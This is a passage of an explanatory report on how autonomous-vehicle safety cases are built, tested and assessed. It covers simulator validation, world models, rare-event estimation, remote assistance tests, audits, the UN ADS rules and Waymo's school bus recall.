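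The software from Possenti and colleagues simulates 94 kinds of sensor fault, which form 4,371 pairs, so testing every pair at every moment of every scene is impractical. Engineers can begin with pairs that share a cause, such as the failure of two sensors on one power supply, and with faults that stay hidden until another occurs, such as a dead backup battery.

### When to believe a simulator

If a simulator is easier than the real world, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. If it is harder or merely different, engineers spend their time on failures that would never occur on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these errors false confidence and false alarms. False confidence is the more dangerous of the two for a safety case.

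A small error in the model of the vehicle can make a car that stops safely in simulation hit someone on the road. Suppose a simulated car at 50 km/h has a brake delay of 0.1 seconds and slows at 6 metres per second squared, so it stops in 17.5 metres. If a worker is 20.5 metres ahead, it stops with 3 metres to spare. The real car, on a damp street, has a delay of 0.2 seconds and slows at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.1 metres to stop, so it hits the worker at about 14 km/h. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) lists other reasons the same command moves a real car differently, including its steering ratio and the grip of its tyres.

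Engineers need to check the simulator's models of the vehicle, the sensors and other road users separately. They can check the vehicle model by giving the real and simulated cars the same commands and comparing their motion on dry, wet and sloping roads. They can check the sensor models by recreating a real scene and comparing what the perception software detects in the real and simulated images, because images that look alike to a person may differ in ways that affect a neural network. They can check the models of other road users by comparing how often simulated and real drivers yield, how large a gap they accept and how hard they brake.

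Pedestrians are especially hard to model. *AETHER* (2026) observes that pedestrians in most driving simulators have limited or no response to the car under test. A test could raise false alarms if a simulated worker never steps back when the car creeps forward, or give false confidence if the worker always does.

A simulation built from accurate parts can still give a wrong result, so the last check is to run matched tests in simulation and with the real car. In a small example, *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a real automated drive on a 450-metre residential street in Munich with two simulations of the same street, one using conventional computer graphics and one using images reconstructed from the recording. A safety case needs many more matched tests, including ones the car fails. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would be failures in reality, a company must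 repeat about 300 independent simulated passes with the real car and see no failures.

Such evidence is uncommon. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. ISO is preparing a standard for assessing virtual test environments, but it excludes the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models, so companies will have to justify those models by other means.

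A company should also state where its simulator must not be trusted. It might accept simulated results for dry roads up to 60 km/h but not for spray, ice or workers directing traffic by hand. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a similar proposal for UN rules, which would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. The limits are most useful if the test software marks any result outside them as invalid.

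### Learned world models as simulators

Some simulators now generate the whole scene with a world model, a neural network that produces the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's actions. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates both camera and lidar data, and engineers can move road users, change the car's route or describe new weather in words. Waymo's examples, which include a tornado, an elephant and a vehicle driving the wrong way, show that the simulator can create events too rare to record. The announcement gives no figures on how often the simulator's results match those on real roads.

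The main alternative is to rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. The images degrade as the car moves away from the recorded path. A world model can still produce convincing images off that path, but they may be wrong. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of 200 papers, warns that video can look flawless and still be physically impossible.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the training data. World models learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, so they have few examples of what follows a bad decision. If the tested software drives into the cones, the world model might generate a street in which the cones have vanished. The model is least reliable when the tested car does something unusual, which is often what a safety test is meant to examine.

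One proposal sets out five levels of evidence for driving simulators. At the first level, the video only looks realistic. At the second, the scene responds to the car's actions. At the third, it responds correctly within stated limits, and the simulator rejects tests outside them. The fourth requires a way to tell whether the simulator or the car caused a failure. At the fifth, a company has measured how well simulated results predict real ones, and only then do passes within the limits count as safety evidence. In a trial of the lower levels on two driving world models, the one with more realistic video was worse at following the commanded actions.

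*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares NVIDIA's own world model with a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets. Four driving systems each drove for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes in both simulators. Both simulators ranked the four in the same order by number of incidents, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. This shows that the simulators agreed on the ranking, but not that the world model is a "faithful proxy" for the real world, as NVIDIA concludes, because the comparison included no real driving. It also counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two or one camera, so the result doesn't show that the world model could reveal a subtle fault in a software update.

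### Covering scenarios and estimating rare events

A million simulated miles on an empty road reveal little about work zones, so a company also has to show that its scenarios cover the ODD. If it describes a lane closure by six factors, such as lighting, road surface and the worker's position, with five values each, there are 15,625 combinations. 25 carefully chosen tests can include every combination of values from any two factors, but only a fifth of the combinations from three. A car that fails only with low sun, a wet road and a worker in dark clothing could easily pass all 25.

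Choosing the factors also requires judgement. The French transport ministry's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023) recommends including reasonably foreseeable unsafe behaviour by others, such as driving the wrong way. Draft UN guidance calls for covering the operating environment, driving competences, types of scenario and traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) notes that none of these is sufficient alone.

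Coverage shows which situations a company has tested, but not how often the car would fail in service. To estimate how often rare failures would occur, engineers can use importance sampling, which makes the dangerous situation much more common in the tests and then reduces its weight in the result to compensate.

Suppose a worker steps out at one in 1,000 lane closures, and the car hits the worker in 2% of those cases. The collision rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 per 100,000 closures. If engineers simulate 10,000 closures, with workers stepping out as often as they do on real roads, they should expect 0.2 collisions and have an 82% chance of seeing none.

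Now they make the worker step out in half of the 10,000 simulations. In those 5,000 runs they should see about 100 collisions. Each run then receives a weight:

weight = frequency in real driving / frequency in the tests

For runs with a worker stepping out, the weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. For the others it is 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If all 100 collisions involve a worker stepping out, the estimated rate is

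(100 × 0.002) / 10,000 = 0.00002

which is again 2 per 100,000. With 100 collisions, the typical error is about 10%. Natural proportions would need about five million simulations to reach the same precision.

The method works well for a known danger but can miss an unknown one. If the car hits something in one of the ordinary runs, that collision has a weight of 1.998 and raises the estimate from 2 to about 22 per 100,000. If the 5,000 ordinary runs contain no collision, the true rate in such runs could still be as high as 60 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. A company therefore needs enough ordinary runs. It also has to measure on real roads how often workers step out, because if they do so twice as often as assumed, the true collision rate is twice the estimate.

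### Testing the people in the same loop

The same methods can test the exchange between the car and the people who support it.

| Failure | How to create it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Give the car a false answer in scenes that also mislead people | How often the car acts on it |
| Delayed advice | Hold back a correct answer until the scene has changed | Whether the car discards it |
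| Lost connection | Cut the link at every stage of a manoeuvre | Where and how the car stops |
| Operator overload | Send real agents a surge of simulated requests and emergency calls | Waiting times, errors and how soon the company withdraws cars |
| Unresponsive driver | Have a driver ignore takeover requests in a simulator or on a track | Whether the warnings and the stop follow in time |

One kind of test is not enough to cover wrong advice. For example, Waymo's check that its ADS rejects unsafe paths would not have caught the false answer in Austin.

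The timing of the cut matters in a lost-connection test, as it does in a frozen-camera test. A car that loses the link before leaving its lane may just have to wait longer, but one that loses it halfway across the centre line could be left facing oncoming traffic. For an eight-second manoeuvre, cutting the link at each tenth of a second takes 80 runs per scene. Some runs should freeze the agent's video while commands still get through, because an agent may keep giving advice based on the old picture. Some runs also need another car behind, as in the earlier simulation by members of Brettin's team, because a sudden stop looks harmless on an empty road.

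A company can easily run an overload test in open loop by mistake, for example by replaying the requests from a busy day and measuring how long its agents take to answer. The replay leaves out the extra requests that slow answers cause when waiting cars block junctions and the cars they block send requests too, as happened in San Francisco. In a closed-loop drill, real agents answer requests from a simulated fleet, and each late or wrong answer changes the requests that follow. The drill should include the staff who answer emergency calls and the managers who can suspend the service, since both were part of the failure in San Francisco. It should also run at the end of a long shift, when agents may be tired.

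To simulate drivers in the car, engineers can draw response times from the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, and include some drivers who never respond. They also need drivers who respond too late. A driver who wakes after 11 seconds and grabs the wheel may interrupt a stop or lane change that the car has already begun. The driver's and the software's actions may each be reasonable, but the combination is dangerous. Tests that include only drivers who respond promptly or never respond would miss this case.

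## Getting the case assessed and keeping it true in service

Someone other than the engineers who build and test a system has to check its safety case, because those engineers are prone to confirmation bias. Even a good check goes out of date as the company changes the software, expands the fleet and sends its cars to new cities.

### Judging one claim at a time

A reviewer who judges a safety case by overall impression can easily miss a weak branch. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, propose scoring every claim separately. They distinguish procedural support (the company has specified a process for the claim) from implementation support (it can show that staff applied the process). The reviewer scores the status of the evidence independently of both.

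For the claim that remote agents rarely give wrong answers about school buses, a reviewer might ask:

| What the reviewer scores | Question | Possible reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural support | Has the company specified how to measure wrong answers? | The procedure covers only newly trained agents |
| Implementation support | Did every site follow the procedure? | The night shift has no records for three months |
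| Evidence status | Are the results complete and current? | The company has since reworded the question |

The separate scores reveal different problems. One company may have an excellent procedure that nobody follows, while another relies on careful staff who have written nothing down, so the work stops when they leave.

A claim can be false even when the process behind it is sound. If the company follows its procedure perfectly and finds that agents miss 4% of buses with active signals, against a limit of 2%, the claim fails. The reviewer must therefore compare the results themselves with the acceptance criterion. Schnelle and colleagues call their method a starting point and "not conclusive on its own".

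Combining the scores can also hide a problem. If 495 of 500 claims have full support and five have none, the average is 99%, even if one of the five concerns children crossing in front of a bus. A reviewer who checks 50 of the 500 at random has only a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. It is better to start with the claims whose failure would do the most harm.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes another method, in which the reviewer compares the argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy framework, and then rates the quality of the evidence. Wagner used it on several safety cases that developers were still working on, when a missing branch of the argument is easier to add. But a reviewer who relies on the comparison may overlook a hazard that is also missing from the case used for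 comparison.

### Independence and the TÜV SÜD audit

The people behind both methods have an interest in the outcome. Waymo (2024) named Favarò as its head of safety best practices, and the scores are mainly for a company's internal decisions. Wagner helped write the framework that serves as the model. Their methods may still be good, but the person who applies them should be able to reach an unwelcome conclusion without being penalized for it.

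Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance.

| | Safety case programme | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, plus interviews with staff | Training and working practices, including a site visit of several days |
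| What they compared it with | Industry guidance on assessing safety cases, and the standard ISO 15026-2 | Industry guidance on remote assistance |
| Result that Waymo announced | The programme follows the guidance and meets the standard | Policies and practices follow the guidance |
| What the announcement leaves out | Whether individual claims are true and the risk targets strict enough | Error rates, waiting times and performance in a surge |

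The guidance came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Waymo says it has spent years "informing industry best practices". The audit is therefore evidence that Waymo does what the industry considers good practice, but it doesn't establish whether that practice is good enough.

Within weeks of the audit, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, and in January an agent wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus. Neither event proves that the auditors made a mistake, since even a well-trained agent can misjudge a bus. But a safety case should not cite the audit as evidence of the agents' error rate or their capacity in an emergency. To provide that evidence, auditors would have to compare a sample of the agents' recorded answers with what the buses did next, and run an unannounced overload drill.

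Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and recommended that the agency or independent experts evaluate them. An auditor hired by the company may be lenient in the hope of more work. A regulator has no such incentive but may lack specialists, so California has good reason to let its DMV call in outside experts.

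### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They voted on two matching texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because two treaties with different members provide for international vehicle rules.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the manufacturer's main duties under the draft. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which sets out the responsibilities and procedures for controlling risk from development to daily service, with regular independent audits inside and outside the company. It must write a safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. It must also test on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and show that its simulators are credible. Authorities may demand demonstrations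 or further tests. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and investigate and report dangerous events, using data that each vehicle records.

The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules require driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human's, but they set no numerical threshold. Under the draft guidance, each manufacturer should explain how it determined and applied the standard. Consumer Reports objects that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria.

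This flexibility allows one set of rules to cover a robotaxi and a freight truck, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case. Under the treaty behind Regulation 185, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. A lenient authority could therefore affect road safety in other member countries. The regulation sets competence requirements for authorities that grant approvals, but even a competent authority may have to improvise. Britain has since pointed out that some requirements in the text have no provision for assessing them.

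#### Remote staff in the text

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft that governments voted on mentions remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination, which means disabling the automated driving from a distance until someone lifts the order. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, asked in April for definitions of the other kinds of remote support.

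The drafting group had not agreed on any. A later proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as the same thing. In both, the ADS needs support with tactical functions but still performs the entire driving task. Yet the UN definition of the driving task includes tactical functions, and in EU law, deciding whether to overtake is one of them. This supports Koopman's argument that remote assistants do some of the driving.

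In October, Britain proposed sorting remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the first step would be to agree on definitions without adding duties. New requirements might follow for what an ADS must do when expected remote support does not arrive. Those would be more useful than the definitions, because that is what happened to San Francisco's stalled cars. French guidance is already stricter. Under DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a system that relies on remote intervention to operate safely must include that intervention in its safety demonstration.

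Reporting has similar gaps. Under one proposal, the guidance would no longer list departures from the safety case's remote procedures as reportable failures, because those procedures are not among the requirements for the ADS itself (GlobalAutoRegs). The standards body SAE also pointed out that the text does not require a report when a car reaches its safe state in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs). If a robotaxi stops as designed in front of an ambulance, the stop might therefore go unreported unless another criterion applies. The expert group has deferred the issue of stopping places that contribute to a collision to its next phase of work.

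#### Legal status in December 2026

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. That is unlikely, since more than half took part in the June vote and all of them agreed. The regulation will not bind members that object or give notice that they will not yet apply it.

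Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to the other treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It imposes no duties on companies until a country writes it into national law. Members are expected to consider doing so, but they can decline and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Law and proposals around the world

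| Place | Law now | Proposed or not yet in effect |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Approval rules for fully automated vehicles, dating from 2022 | UN Regulation 185 |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Much of the detailed regulation that the Act needs |
| China | Mandatory standard published in July 2026 | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |
| California | Permits that require a safety case | Stronger local support requirements from 2028 |
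| United States, federal | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; crash reporting; recalls | SELF DRIVE Act; voluntary guidance |

In the EU, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure and technical requirements for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission amended it in 2026.

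Britain's Act requires a company to take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. It also provides for licensed operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's standard covers level 3 and level 4 systems. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. A company that prepared only for the UN text could therefore fail to meet the Chinese rules.

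California's approvals depend on where and how a company operates. In November 2025 the DMV approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and its use of a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then had to ask the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The DMV can also restrict a permit, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

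No US federal law requires a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes once they are on the road, through defect investigations and recalls. Federal standards have to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a flexible safety argument. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the UN text into regulation, even though it voted for the text.

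The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Congress has also considered automated vehicles in a broader transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. In July, NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary.

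### Measuring whether a claim still holds

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that shows whether a claim is still true in service. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses. For the school bus claim, the number of illegal passes per 10,000 stopped buses would be a leading indicator, because it can rise long before a car hits a child.

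Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 tested two common leading indicators on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it indicated more risk for a randomly chosen crash than for a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other at their current speeds, scored 0.832. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect indicator would score 1.

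Even an indicator with a score that high produces mostly false alarms, because crashes are so rare. Suppose it flags 80% of clips that lead to a crash and 20% of ordinary ones, and one clip in 100,000 leads to a crash. Out of a million clips, it flags eight that lead to a crash and about 200,000 ordinary ones. It may still be useful for comparing one month or software version with another. The recordings also came from human drivers, so a company would have to check that the indicators work for its ADS.

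Neither indicator would detect a car that passes a stopped school bus on an empty road, because nothing is close to the car. Indicators have to come from the claims in the safety case, and each needs a count of opportunities to fail as well as failures. Ten passes in a month could be an improvement if the fleet met five times as many stopped buses as the month before.

### When to restrict or ground a fleet

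The company should decide in advance which indicator readings will trigger action and name someone with the authority to take it. An indicator has little effect if managers decide how to respond only after it worsens, when stopping the service would cost money and embarrass them.

Suppose a company accepts at most one illegal pass per 10,000 stopped buses, and its fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week. At that limit it should expect an average of 0.5 passes a week. If passes occur independently, the chance of three or more in a week is

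1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

where λ is the expected number.

| True passes per 10,000 buses | Expected per week | Chance of three or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the limit) | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 88% |

A trigger of three passes in a week would cause a false alarm about once every 70 weeks if the true rate were at the limit. It would usually catch a tenfold increase within a week, but would take about five weeks on average to catch a threefold increase, by which time about eight cars would have passed a bus. A second trigger of nine passes in eight weeks would have an 85% chance of catching the threefold increase within its first eight weeks, and a 2% chance of a false alarm over eight weeks at the limit.

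These figures assume that the company detects every pass. If its monitoring misses 40% of them, the chance of catching the tenfold increase in a given week falls from 88% to 58%. Missed events make the fleet look safer than it is and delay the response, so the company has to measure what share of passes it detects before it sets the trigger.

The response should depend on the possible harm and on how many cars share the fault:

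| Event | Possible response |
|---|---|
| One illegal pass | Find the cause and search other cars' recordings for similar cases |
| Either trigger reached | Keep driverless cars off school bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times |
| Another pass from a cause the company had repaired | Withdraw the claim that the repair works and restrict service until new evidence supports it |
| A fault across the fleet that could soon kill someone | Stop all driverless trips |

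Stopping all trips at once can create new hazards, as the stranded cars in San Francisco did. Managers need to know where the cars will go, who will collect those that cannot drive and how emergency crews can reach the company. The European Commission has proposed amending the UN rules to include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Re-arguing the case after an update

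Each software release can invalidate evidence for claims that seem unrelated to the change. For example, a better perception network may resolve easy scenes by itself, so remote agents receive only hard ones. Their error rate could then rise even though their training and the way they work haven't changed.

| Change | Claims to check again | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New perception network | Detection, onboard checks, and agents' error rates on the questions they now receive | Brake tests |
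| New wording on the agents' screen | Agents' understanding and error rates | Perception and brake tests |
| New city | Local signs, traffic laws, school buses and emergency contacts | Tests of the computer and its backup power |
| New vehicle | Sensor positions, stopping distances and access for emergency crews | Tests of how agents understand questions |

Road evidence often accumulates too slowly to keep up with software changes. To support the limit of one pass in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the fleet in the example must encounter about 30,000 stopped buses without passing any, which takes six weeks of driving. If the company replaces the software every two weeks, no version reaches that total.

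The company therefore has to argue that some of the old evidence applies to the new version. It can run both versions on every recorded encounter with a school bus and examine each case where their decisions differ. It can then use closed-loop simulation to find out what would have happened next in those cases. If the versions make the same decisions in all the recordings, the old record is stronger evidence about the new version, though not for buses unlike any in the recordings.

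Regulators have to decide which changes need a new approval. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how manufacturers manage their AI, including its training data, testing and changes, so that manufacturers would not need a new approval for each updated model. This would let manufacturers deliver urgent repairs quickly. But it would also make regulators depend on the manufacturer's own judgement that a change is safe, and Waymo's school bus repair shows how that can go wrong.

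### The school bus recall

On 22 September 2025, an empty Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA knew of the incident only from a media report. It reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before, and opened an investigation on 17 October.

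| Date | Event | What it meant for the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes updating the affected cars | Waymo needs evidence that the repair works |
| Later in November | Austin's school district reports five more passes after the update | The repair has not stopped the behaviour |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall with the November update as the remedy | The remedy already has reported failures |
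| January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer | The behaviour has a second possible cause |
| 25 March 2026 | Another car passes a bus in Austin | Doubt about the claim remains |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles | NHTSA will assess the remedy and the causes of later incidents |

In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Opening one does not mean it has found fault. NHTSA opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified came after the November update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

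Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not stop the cars from passing stopped buses entirely, but it may have made them do so less often. Suppose the cars met 20,000 stopped buses before the update and passed 20, then met 60,000 afterwards and passed 30. The update would have halved the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, yet 60% of the passes would have come after it. Waymo's fleet did grow, and the investigation probably also led more people to report incidents. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

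St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied it had received no school bus citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. Citations are also a different measure from NHTSA's count of reported incidents, because a citation requires someone to record the pass and an authority to issue a penalty.

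The absence of citations could still be good evidence of a real improvement where buses carry cameras, but it would be much weaker evidence where they don't. If cameras in one district had led to two citations a month, the chance of none in five school months at the same rate would be about one in 22,000. A real improvement would then be a much more likely explanation than luck, provided that the district still enforced the law in the same way and the cars still met as many buses.

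An improvement since March would support a claim about the software and procedures Waymo uses now, but it would not show that the November update was an adequate remedy. To assess the two separately, investigators need to know, for each software version, how many stopped buses the cars met, how many they passed and why they passed each one. Waymo could publish this data without waiting for NHTSA to finish.
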